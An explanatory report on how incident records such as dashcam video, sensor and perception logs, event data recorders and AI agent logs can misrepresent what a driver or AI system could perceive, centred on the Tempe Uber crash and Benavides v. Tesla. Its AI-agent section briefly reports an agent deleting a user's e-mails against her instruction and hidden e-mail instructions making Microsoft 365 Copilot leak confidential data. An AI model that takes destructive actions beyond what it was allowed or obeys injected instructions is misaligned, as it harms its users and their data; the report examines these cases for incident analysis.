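# When recorded evidence misrepresents what an AI system or a human could perceive

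## What an incident reviewer must decide, and from which records

An incident reviewer tries to establish what happened in an accident or technical failure, and why. In many reviews, the conclusion depends on whether an observer could have noticed something in time to act. The observer may be a driver, a police officer, a radiologist, a self-driving car or a program that manages someone's e-mail.

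Reviewers can seldom put themselves where the observer was, so they work from records. A record is anything stored about an incident, including video, sensor data, logs, transcripts, and the working text that some AI models write. Few records are made to answer the reviewer's question. Engineers keep logs to find software faults, for example, and schools install cameras to watch their grounds. A reviewer who treats a record as a copy of what the observer perceived can make mistakes, because a record can show either less or more than the observer could have perceived.

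### Five facts that reviewers run together

Someone who writes that a hazard "was visible" may mean any of the following:

1. Presence: the thing was there.
2. Signal: light, sound or data from it reached the observer's eye or sensor.
3. Detection: the observer registered that something was there.
4. Recognition: the observer identified it as a hazard.
5. Time: enough time remained to respond.

A record often proves one of these and leaves the rest open. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, based its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), on video from a school surveillance camera and the car's own cameras. According to the NTSB, the girl got out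 of the last of five cars in a queue and crossed quickly in front of that car, behind a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. Footage from the school camera can prove her presence in the street, but not that any light from her had yet reached the Waymo car, which was approaching from the far side of the Suburban.

An experiment showed that radiologists can look directly at an object without reporting it. Harvard researchers asked 24 radiologists to search five CT scans for lung nodules and faded a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking confirmed that 12 of them had looked directly at it, according to the review *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. An eye tracker records where the eye pointed, so its data can show that the image fell on the retina but not whether the radiologist noticed it. *Inattentional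 blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cautions that the experimenters did not specify how they decided which answers counted as noticing the gorilla.

Recognition can fail after detection has succeeded. Also in January 2026, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The prompt is good evidence that the software had detected the bus, and the reply shows that the worker failed to recognize it as a school bus with active signals. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and a reviewer cannot tell from video which of their drivers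 missed the stop arms and which saw them and kept going.

Recognizing a hazard and having enough time to avoid it can each occur without the other. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its system detected the Santa Monica girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If so, the car responded at once and still hit her. This is Waymo's interpretation of its own data; the NTSB's account includes the 17 mph and the braking but no impact speed.

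In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian, who then fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together a timeline from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The pedestrian entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the car didn't send its braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact.

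Other writers divide the sequence differently. In *Photographs vs. Reality*, the vision researcher Marc Green traces seven stages, from searching the scene to responding. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the errors of AI systems into observation, understanding, decision-making and action. Both lists begin with what the observer does, but a reviewer also needs presence and signal. Most records are strongest on those two points, and it is easy to mistake a strong record of presence for a record of every later stage.

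### Detectable, detected and to blame

A thing is detectable if a given observer could have noticed it, in the conditions of the moment, early enough to matter. Green criticizes the courtroom phrase "available to be seen" by asking, "seen by whom under what conditions?" Likewise, "detectable" means little until the reviewer has specified the observer and the conditions.

*The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reviews an outdoor experiment in which volunteers ran behind a researcher and counted how often the researcher touched their head, while three men staged a fight beside the path. The fight was noticed by 35 percent of the runners at night and 56 percent in daylight. In daylight with no counting to do, 72 percent noticed it. Whether the fight was detectable therefore has no yes-or-no answer, only a rate that varies with the light and the task. Since 44 percent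 of the runners who were counting in daylight missed the fight, one such runner's failure to notice it is poor evidence that nobody could have seen it.

How often people miss something in plain view also depends on the observer. According to Hults and colleagues, about 58 percent of police trainees in a simulated traffic stop failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else. *A survey of what legal populations believe and know about inattentional blindness* cites earlier research in which people overestimated how likely they were to notice such things. A reviewer's own sense that "anyone would have seen that" is therefore weak evidence.

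The question "detectable by whom?" has at least two possible answers when the observer is a machine. The Cruise car's sensors had a clear view of the pedestrian before she stepped off the curb, and its software tracked her for about 36 seconds. The software dropped the track two seconds before impact and classified her only intermittently afterwards. She was detectable to a system with those sensors and better tracking. Whether the system as built could reliably detect her is a separate question, and Koopman faults the engineering report on the crash for switching between standards of comparison.

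Assigning blame requires considering duties, roles and traffic rules, which a finding about what someone or something could perceive does not cover. Cruise's outside lawyers wrote that the accident would not have occurred but for the Nissan's driver. Koopman calls that narrowly true and asks what the robotaxi could have done. Both can be right, because finding that someone else started the chain of events doesn't settle what the car could have noticed. By regulation, the NTSB keeps the two inquiries separate and does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to react. It also listed the company's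 poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

### Records of people and vehicles

A camera video records the light that reached one lens. It is strongest as evidence of presence. It can show the signal that reached an observer's eye only to the extent that the lens was in the same place, pointed the same way and handled light similarly. The Austin bus had stop-arm cameras, which record vehicles that fail to stop. They point from the bus toward the offending car, roughly the reverse of the view needed to judge what its driver saw.

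An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without continuous human control, produces two records that people often treat as one. The sensor log samples the signal by storing the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The perception log samples detection and recognition by storing the software's interpretation of that output: a list of objects, each with a position, a predicted path and a class such as "pedestrian". Engineers keep both logs to debug and improve the system.

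A camera can record something that the software detects but does not recognize. After the Cruise car had run over the pedestrian, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. Koopman notes that her lower legs were visible in a wide-angle side camera the whole time, and that the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Just before impact, the software had braked for "occupied space", meaning it had detected something with almost no recognition of what it was.

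Event data recorders, loosely called black boxes, record an ordinary car's speed, braking and throttle just before a crash so that investigators can work out how it was moving. An impact above a set threshold, an airbag deployment or a similar event triggers the recording, so an incident like the Austin bus pass would normally leave no record. The 2006 US rule required five seconds of pre-crash data at two samples a second, and a car at 45 mph covers 33 feet between samples. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later found that five seconds often missed critical maneuvers at intersections and in road departures. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases in 20 seconds of data at ten samples a second on new vehicles from September 2028.

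Finer-grained data will help with timing, but the recorder records only the driver's response. A trace with no braking is equally consistent with a driver who never saw the hazard and one who saw it and froze.

A speech transcript records what someone put into words, so it is evidence of what they recognized, usually with a delay. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. The car's software had logged a side impact, while one account of what the staff observed reads "You could see and hear the bumps". A statement like this can prove that a person recognized something, but silence is much weaker evidence that they didn't, because people do not narrate everything they notice.

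### Language models, agents and their logs

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and writes text in reply. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A model by itself can only produce text, so developers wrap it in software called a scaffold, which gives it tools such as a web browser or access to files.

An agent is a model and a scaffold working together. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and determines for itself how to accomplish a task. In each turn of the loop, the scaffold assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, earlier messages and the results of earlier tool use. The model reads this text and writes a reply, which may include a command such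 as "open this file". The scaffold carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the loop starts again.

That package is the model's context. At that step, the model has only its context and what it learned in training to go on. Context is to the model what light entering the eye is to a driver. A file on the same computer or a message on the user's screen is part of the agent's surroundings, but it doesn't reach the model unless the scaffold puts it into the context. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not observe all the error messages in the terminal, the window where programs print their output.

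An activity log stores the inputs and outputs of an agent and its components. Developers use it for debugging and for scoring tests. If the log includes the model's own input, it can record exactly what the model received, which no video can do for a human eye. Many logs also hold other material. Dubois and colleagues use "log" for any record that an AI system generates in use, including terminal commands and scores, and much of that never passes through the model. For this reason, Ezell and colleagues want a separate log for each component. The log format in *inspect ai.event*, documentation from the UK AI Security Institute, has one field for what a tool returned and another for any bytes cut off, and a reviewer has to read both.

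A reasoning trace is text that a model writes while working toward an answer or action, because working through a problem in writing tends to improve the result. The trace gives partial evidence of what the model recognized and how it chose its response, though it does not always reflect what determined the output. Reviewers still lose useful evidence when there is no trace. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. From the public record, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them and complied anyway.

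### Two directions of error

For people and for machines alike, a record can understate what was perceivable or overstate it.

| Observer | The record shows too little | The record shows too much |
|---|---|---|
| Human | An underexposed night video turns a dimly lit pedestrian black | A wide-angle video puts something from the edge of a driver's view near the middle of a small screen |
| Machine | A list of detected objects omits something the sensors captured | A chat history displays an instruction that was no longer in the model's context |

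A crossing car may first appear in a driver's far periphery, where, as Green explains, both resolution and attention are low. A wide-angle image shrinks the scene to a small picture, so the same car appears close to the viewer's line of sight.

A real example of the chat-history case involves Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, who connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to suggest deletions but "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages anyway. According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a scaffold replaces older text with a shorter summary to save space, and the instruction was lost in the process. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced her explanation on his weblog, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records the same account. The chat shows an order and an agent that disobeyed it, but if Yue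 is right, the order was no longer in the context when the deleting began. The chat also includes her later messages, such as "Stop don't do anything", but a reviewer cannot tell from the chat alone whether or when the scaffold passed them to the model.

A misleading video can help or hurt a driver, depending on how it errs. It helps if it is too dark, because hazards look harder to see than they were, and hurts if it shows things at the edge of the driver's vision as clearly as things at the center. With AI agents, a misleading record often leads a team to fix the wrong thing. A team that mistakes the chat history for the model's input may retrain the model to follow instructions when the fault is in how the scaffold summarizes that history.

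A reviewer also cannot assume that a record errs in the same direction throughout. Green notes that an ordinary photograph cannot capture the full range of contrast in a night scene. A long exposure makes marker lamps and reflective tape far brighter than they looked to anyone on the road, while a short one makes a pedestrian in dark clothes disappear into the background.

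## The Tempe video and what a driver could have seen

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The road had street lights, but no crosswalk at that point. Uber paid an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. A video of the collision was public within three days, and it shaped the first judgments of whether Vasquez could have prevented it.

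### The video and the first verdict

Uber had fitted the car with a dashcam system with one camera facing the road and another facing the driver's seat. According to the NTSB, Herzberg first becomes visible in the road-facing video about two seconds before impact. Her white shoes appear first, then the rims of the bicycle's wheels. She was wearing blue jeans and a dark coat, and the bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. In the video, the road looks black and empty until she appears in the headlights.

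Vasquez described it in much the same way. In her emergency call she said that a bicyclist "shot out in the street", according to Wired's account of her case, *'I'm the Operator'* (2022). The next day Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", whether a person or the software was driving, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". Jalopnik's *Video Shows Pedestrian In Fatal Uber Crash Stepped In Front* makes clear that Moir was relying on the videos, which the police did not then plan to release.

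The police changed their minds and posted the footage on Twitter on March 21. The county attorney, Bill Montgomery, had warned them that releasing it could jeopardize Vasquez's right to fair proceedings. Moir told Wired that public pressure was "considerable" and that the police wanted to show they had nothing to hide.

Some viewers had doubts at once. Moir had also passed on the driver's account that the person walked out "like a flash", but Fortune (2018) pointed out that Herzberg appeared to be in the middle of the road when the car hit her. In IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall estimated how long she had been crossing. To reach the point of impact, she had to cross two turn lanes, a through lane and half of the car's own lane, or about 42 feet. At 3.5 feet per second, the walking speed that engineers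 assume when they time crossing signals, that takes more than ten seconds, but the video shows her for only the last two.

Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars who had worked at Google, estimated in *It certainly looks bad for Uber* (2018) that, judging by the video alone, the driver had about 1.5 seconds of warning, too little for any human to brake in time. But the human eye has a much better dynamic range than this camera, so it can make out very bright and very dark things at once. Templeton thought a person should have been able to see Herzberg more than five seconds before impact. On this view, Moir reasoned correctly from the footage but was wrong to treat it as the driver's view.

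Local people also posted night videos of the same road on YouTube to show that the Uber footage was far too dark, according to AZ Bike Law, a blog about Arizona cycling law. About a week after the crash, reporters from a Phoenix weekly filmed the site with a GoPro at the same time of night. Their video showed more light on the road than Uber's did, according to Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019). The nearest street lamp stood 47 feet from the point of impact.

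The brighter videos show that a different camera could make the same road look much lighter. But a GoPro can also make a night scene look too bright, so someone had to go to the site and look to establish what a driver would have seen.

### From "difficult to avoid" to "entirely avoidable"

Tempe police took the SUV back to Mill Avenue at 10 p.m. on March 22, with NTSB investigators present. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood with a bicycle at several points along her likely path. Another officer drove toward the area at 5 mph and reported seeing the stand-in from 637 feet away. The investigators judged that the street lights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to detect her movements, and they found that visibility at the site was "considerably greater" than the video suggests.

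The 637 feet is closer to an upper limit than to a typical distance. The officer at the wheel knew that a target would appear and, at 5 mph, had far longer to look for it than a driver at normal speed. A driver who wasn't expecting a pedestrian would probably notice one at a shorter distance.

The police seem to have recognized this, because they used a much shorter distance in their report. According to Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash 'Avoidable,' Driver's Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck*, detectives used textbooks and their simulation to estimate that 85 percent of motorists could have seen Herzberg from 143 feet. That is only slightly farther than the video implies, since a car at 44 mph covers about 129 feet in two seconds. Yet in the report, released in June 2018, the police called the crash "entirely avoidable".

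An Arizona Republic article quoted by AZ Bike Law explains how the police reached this conclusion. They first assumed a hypothetical driver would react in half a second, based on Vasquez's reaction once she saw Herzberg. That driver would have stopped 42.6 feet before the point of impact. A driver who took 1.25 seconds to react would have skidded past that point, but braking would have delayed the car enough for Herzberg to walk clear. Phoenix New Times gives figures that appear to describe this second case. The car would have arrived 0.57 seconds later, and in that time Herzberg would have walked another 2.64 feet, more than the 2.1 feet she needed to get clear.

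Assuming that the driver first saw Herzberg at 143 feet reproduces both results to within a few feet. So the police reversed their chief's verdict by assuming a very quick driver, or else by relying on a margin of about six inches, and not by assuming much more visibility than the video shows. "Entirely avoidable" is a strong conclusion to draw from that calculation, though better evidence later supported it. Moir backed away from the first verdict, saying "Perhaps I should have worded it differently".

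Montgomery's office had worked with Uber, so he passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of neighboring Yavapai County. In March 2019 Polk announced that she had found no basis for charging Uber. She sent the question of Vasquez's liability back to Montgomery's office and warned that the video "likely does not accurately depict the events that occurred", as Phoenix New Times' *Prosecutor* (2019) reported. Polk wanted an expert to establish what "the person sitting in the driver's seat" would or should have seen, and when, given the car's speed and the lighting.

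Police ran the lighting study that July. They closed part of the street on a Tuesday night while a man drove another Volvo XC90 near the crash site, according to AP's *Police test lighting in probe of Uber self-driving crash*. Experts from Wolf Technical Services, an Indiana firm, analyzed the lighting and found two to three times as much light as a driver with normal vision needs to see color and fine detail. They concluded that Vasquez could have recognized a person walking across the road 1,700 feet away, with or without headlights, if her eyesight met Arizona's minimum for a license.

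Wolf's experts also tried to find out why the Uber video was so underexposed, but Phoenix New Times quotes them as saying that "no explanation is apparent." The NTSB mentions the darkness, the camera's resolution and the quality of its lens as reasons not to equate the recording with Vasquez's view, but it doesn't identify a specific fault. Investigators also checked the ADS's own forward camera, and Herzberg becomes visible in that footage, too, only about two seconds before impact. Two cameras can both fail to show a dark coat against a dark road, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a human driver could have seen.

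Wolf determined that every street lamp on that stretch was working on the night of the crash, but the NTSB, citing the police officers who attended, reported that one of six was out. That lamp was 158 feet beyond the crash site from the car's direction, so it probably made little difference to the light falling on Herzberg. It could have changed the background behind her, though, so the disagreement is worth resolving.

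### How much distance a driver needed

The estimates range from 129 to 1,700 feet, and whether they matter depends on how much road the car needed to stop. The car's data show that it was traveling at about 44 mph (64.5 feet per second) for most of the last six seconds. Police tested the road surface and found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (32.2 feet per second squared).

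A car keeps going at full speed until the driver brakes, and then it covers more distance as it slows. Suppose the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. This figure isn't a measurement of Vasquez or anyone else, but Templeton thought the best drivers need just under a second and many take between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds.

Reaction distance = 64.5 × 1.5 ≈ 97 feet

Once the brakes are on, the distance depends on the square of the speed:

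Braking distance = 64.5² ÷ (2 × 0.92 × 32.2) ≈ 70 feet

The driver therefore needs about 167 feet. A car at 44 mph covers that in 2.6 seconds, so the driver has to notice Herzberg at least 2.6 seconds before the car would otherwise reach her.

Two seconds of visibility gives the driver only 129 feet, 38 feet too few to stop. The driver would brake for the last 32 feet and still hit Herzberg at about 32 mph. With Templeton's reading of 1.5 seconds, the car would reach her just as the brakes came on. If the video had shown what a person could see, Moir would have been right about a driver with ordinary reactions.

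Wolf's 1,700 feet, by contrast, is about 26 seconds of travel at 44 mph. No driver could have used all of that time, because for most of it Herzberg was not yet in the road. When the car's sensors first registered her, 5.6 seconds before impact, she was about 10 feet from the edge of the median. The police figures imply that she was walking at about 4.6 feet per second, so she had probably stepped off the curb about two seconds earlier, when the car was a little under 500 feet away. A driver could not have seen her crossing any earlier than that, whatever the light.

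The case against the video also doesn't depend on Wolf's figure being accurate. Even if the firm had overestimated the distance tenfold, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react could still have stopped, though only just.

The shape of the road set a tighter limit on when a driver was likely to notice Herzberg. The NTSB found that she was in clear view of the driver's seat starting at 350 feet, but the car was still finishing a long curve at that distance. Drivers in a curve don't usually look outside their own lane, so even an attentive one might have missed her there. The car came out of the curve 243 feet from the point of impact, just after Herzberg had entered the lane next to its own. From then on, she was in the area a driver normally scans on a straight road.

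| Where the driver first notices Herzberg | Distance to the point of impact | Longest reaction time that still allows a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Where she appears in the video | 129 feet | 0.9 seconds |
| Police estimate for 85 percent of motorists | 143 feet | 1.1 seconds |
| Where the car leaves the curve | 243 feet | 2.7 seconds |
| Where the sensors first register her | 350 feet | 4.3 seconds |

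The last column is the distance available minus the 70 feet of braking, divided by the car's speed. At 243 feet, even a driver who is slow to react and needs 2.5 seconds can stop with about 12 feet to spare. Only a driver who reacts very quickly can stop within the distance given by the video.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to detect Herzberg and start responding. Its figures, 1.9 seconds from the end of the curve and 3.5 from the first sensor detection, are slightly lower than those in the table, apparently because the board subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop. A braking car travels only about half as far in that time as one that keeps its speed, so calculating by distance gives the driver more time. By either method, an attentive driver had enough time, barring inattentional blindness.

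### What the operator was looking at

Footage from the other dashcam shows that Vasquez was not watching the road. The NTSB analyzed the footage from the car's entire time on public roads and found that, excluding stops in traffic, she spent 34 percent of the trip looking down toward the bottom of the center console. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, about 23 minutes before the crash. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, including seven glances of at least three seconds. She last looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it.

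The police came to similar figures for a slightly different period. They found that Vasquez's eyes were down for 31 percent of the last 22 minutes, according to Phoenix New Times, and for 5.2 of the 5.7 seconds in which she could have been braking. Sieg (2018), of the radio station KJZZ, reported a police count of more than 200 downward glances in the same 22 minutes. Nobody has seriously disputed that she was looking down, but there is a dispute about what she was looking at, which the camera could not show.

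Before the trip, the video shows Vasquez taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the console, below a tablet that operators used to communicate with the ADS. That spot was outside the camera's view. She had two phones, one personal and one for work, and her accounts of them changed:

- On the night of the crash, she told police that both phones had been in the car but that she hadn't been using them.
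- Two days later, according to Wired, she at first told officers that she'd had only her work phone with her, then handed over both.
- In April 2018 she told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been attending to the tablet.
- In 2023 her lawyers said that her work phone had been on her right knee and that she had been looking at a messaging program Uber employees used. Her personal phone, they said, was on the passenger seat playing a television show. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports this version.

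These accounts can't all be true, but an operator can give a false account without lying. Wired describes another Uber operator, Adam Caplinger, who reported himself for taking a photo at a red light. When managers showed him the dashcam footage, he saw himself still typing on the phone after the car had started moving, and he had no memory of it.

The tablet's log shows no alerts or touches near the time of the crash; Vasquez had last used it about 19 minutes earlier. The log is good evidence that she wasn't pressing anything, but the tablet also displayed the route and the car's movement, and she could have looked at those without leaving an entry. The direction of her gaze is better evidence that she wasn't looking at the tablet, because she looked toward the bottom of the console, below the screen.

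Hulu, a video service, told the police that Vasquez's account had been streaming the talent show *The Voice* from 9:16 until 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole drive. This proves that the show was playing, but she could have been listening without watching. Police found no calls or texts on her phones in the minutes before the crash, but just reading messages in an app might not leave that kind of record.

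The NTSB concluded from the Hulu records, the phone she put in the console and the direction of her gaze that her personal phone had distracted her. The inference is reasonable, but the footage alone can't establish it, because she would look much the same on camera if she had been reading messages on a work phone near her right knee.

In both versions, her eyes were off the road for five of the last six seconds, so which phone she was looking at doesn't affect whether she could have seen Herzberg in time. A jury might still judge her more harshly for watching television on duty than for reading a message from work.

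The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a "typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine closely when it rarely fails. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash and seldom reviewed the footage from its inward-facing cameras. Assuming an attentive driver in the stopping calculation is fair for judging what someone could have seen from that seat, but a lone operator is unlikely to be that attentive after many uneventful loops of the same route.

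### The prosecution

A grand jury indicted Vasquez in August 2020 for negligent homicide, and she faced four to eight years in prison if convicted, according to Wired. She was the only person charged over Herzberg's death.

On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame for putting her in the car alone. NHPR reports that the offense was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed her probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Because she pleaded guilty, there was no trial, and no jury decided which phone she was looking at or from how far away she could have seen Herzberg.

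## Securing the records and finding out what is missing

Investigators of the Tempe crash used records from several companies. Uber had the dashcam footage, the car's sensor data and the tablet's log. The streaming times for *The Voice* came from Hulu, so the police would not have had them if they had searched only the car.

Records like these can disappear within days. Recorders overwrite old data, companies delete files on a schedule, and insurers sell wrecked cars for parts. A reviewer therefore has to secure the records before interpreting them.

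### The first steps

1. List every device and server that could hold a record, including those that belong to other people. The same data often exists in two places, so one copy may survive when someone loses the other.
2. Freeze deletion. Ask each holder in writing to suspend automatic deletion, and keep the hardware away from repair shops and scrapyards. Much deletion happens on a timer, without anyone deciding to destroy evidence.
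3. Copy a device's storage before powering the device on. A computer writes to its own storage as it starts up, and may write over the data that the reviewer needs.
4. Note the clock, the time window and the overwrite rule of each recorder. The clock lets the reviewer line up one record with another. The window and the overwrite rule help to tell whether a missing entry means that nothing happened, that the recorder wasn't running, or that newer data has replaced the entry.
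5. Write down what no recorder captured. Otherwise, people tend to fill the gap with whatever the nearest record shows.

Some laws require operators to keep certain records, but a reviewer shouldn't assume they have complied. Insurers are a common cause of lost records. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that Mike Nelson, a lawyer who has worked with Tesla crash data, advises owners to have the insurer put a wrecked car on hold. He has seen an insurer sell the salvage first, leaving parts "strewn all over North America".

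On the same panel, Philip Koopman, who pieced together the Cruise timeline, described a small memory card inside a Tesla's main computer that can hold data going back to the day the owner bought the car. He advised people to make sure nobody touches the computer and to keep a chain of custody, a written history of who has held the card and what they did with it. Without that history, an opponent can argue that someone changed the data after the crash.

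The third step matters because deleting a file usually just marks its space as free and removes the entry that gives its location. The contents remain until the computer writes over them. A forensic copy reproduces the storage bit for bit, including the free space, so an examiner can look for deleted files without risking the original. An ordinary copy of the visible files would leave out the deleted ones.

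Reviewers can also make simpler mistakes by misreading timestamps. In the Tesla crash described below, the car hit its victims at 9:14 p.m. Florida time, and Tesla's server logged the crash data as arriving at 18:16 Pacific time, which is 9:16 p.m. in Florida. A reviewer who overlooked the time zone would conclude that the data arrived about three hours before the crash. The car's data put one alert at 12:10.314 and the collision at 13:16.427. If those are minutes and seconds, the events were 66 seconds apart, but a reviewer who read them as times of day would place them more than an hour apart.

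Overwrite rules can depend on how bad the crash was. US rules require an ordinary car's event data recorder to lock its data after an airbag deploys, but a later event can replace the record of a milder crash. Driving the car after a minor crash can therefore destroy the evidence of it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, driver-assistance software that could steer and control the car's speed but required him to keep watching the road. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran through a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the Tahoe. She was killed and he was badly injured. Her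 family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective.

Within minutes of the crash, the car packed its video and other data into one file, which Tesla calls a collision snapshot, and uploaded it to the company's servers. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Washington Post) that the servers sent an automated confirmation and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. The data was now on both the servers and the car, but the plaintiffs did not obtain it from either until late 2024.

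Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol, who made the first attempt, asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. The lawyer said no and told him what to put in a letter, according to trial testimony quoted in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*. Riso received call logs and a copy of the owner's manual, but not the snapshot. Investigators should word such requests themselves and ask for everything, because whoever holds the records knows what exists and may prefer a narrow request.

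In June 2019 Riso took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service center. The media control unit runs the center screen, and the Autopilot control unit held the snapshot. A technician plugged the media unit into another Tesla, downloaded some data and told Riso that it was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never powered on the Autopilot unit. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that powering on the unit starts automatic processes, which can include software updates, on the storage that held the snapshot. Nobody had copied the storage first, so the snapshot survived partly by luck.

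The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes Tesla's account of its search. When a snapshot arrives, Tesla's system normally lists it in an index under the ID of the Autopilot computer that sent it. It then unpacks the files and stores them under a second ID that identifies the trip. Tesla could find neither ID and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In May 2024 it told the court that it had nothing more to produce.

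In fact, the snapshot was on Tesla's servers. A search like this one shows only that an index has no matching entry, which can happen because the data never arrived or because it was misfiled. Checking the sender as well is how to tell the two apart. The car's storage still held Tesla's confirmation that the upload had arrived, but the Highway Patrol had the car's computers, and nobody had examined that storage.

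The plaintiffs obtained the computers in August 2024. Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot unit to see what was on it. The plaintiffs were being advised by a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. He objected, telling Thadani and Siddiqui that if he wanted to destroy evidence, "that would be exactly the advice I would give". The two sides agreed on terms, and that October he opened a forensic copy of the unit's storage. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with Tesla's confirmation.

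According to Electrek, the recovered traces included the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. An examiner could use the checksum to test whether a file Tesla later produced was the one the car had sent, because changing the file would almost certainly change the code.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom for a default judgment, which would have given them the win without a trial. She refused in April 2025, writing that she did not find enough evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data. She called Tesla's conduct a "negligent failure" and ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering and testing the data.

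Not everyone accepts that finding. Electrek concludes that Tesla lied, and according to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. That testimony is hard to reconcile with the judge's statement that Tesla had the data on its servers all along, or with Electrek's own report that Tesla eventually produced the untouched file. A reviewer who secures the hardware early and copies the car's storage doesn't need to know who is right, because the copy protects against both carelessness and deceit.

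### Two readings of the annotated video

The hacker used the snapshot to make an annotated video that reconstructs what the car's software detected in each frame. It shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It also shows the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the video showed McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The two readings are compatible, because Smith was talking about what an attentive driver could have done and Schreiber about how the car responded to what it detected.

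The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) lists facts that help both sides. McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet. The car detected a stop sign, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it never sounded an alert about them or applied its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert.

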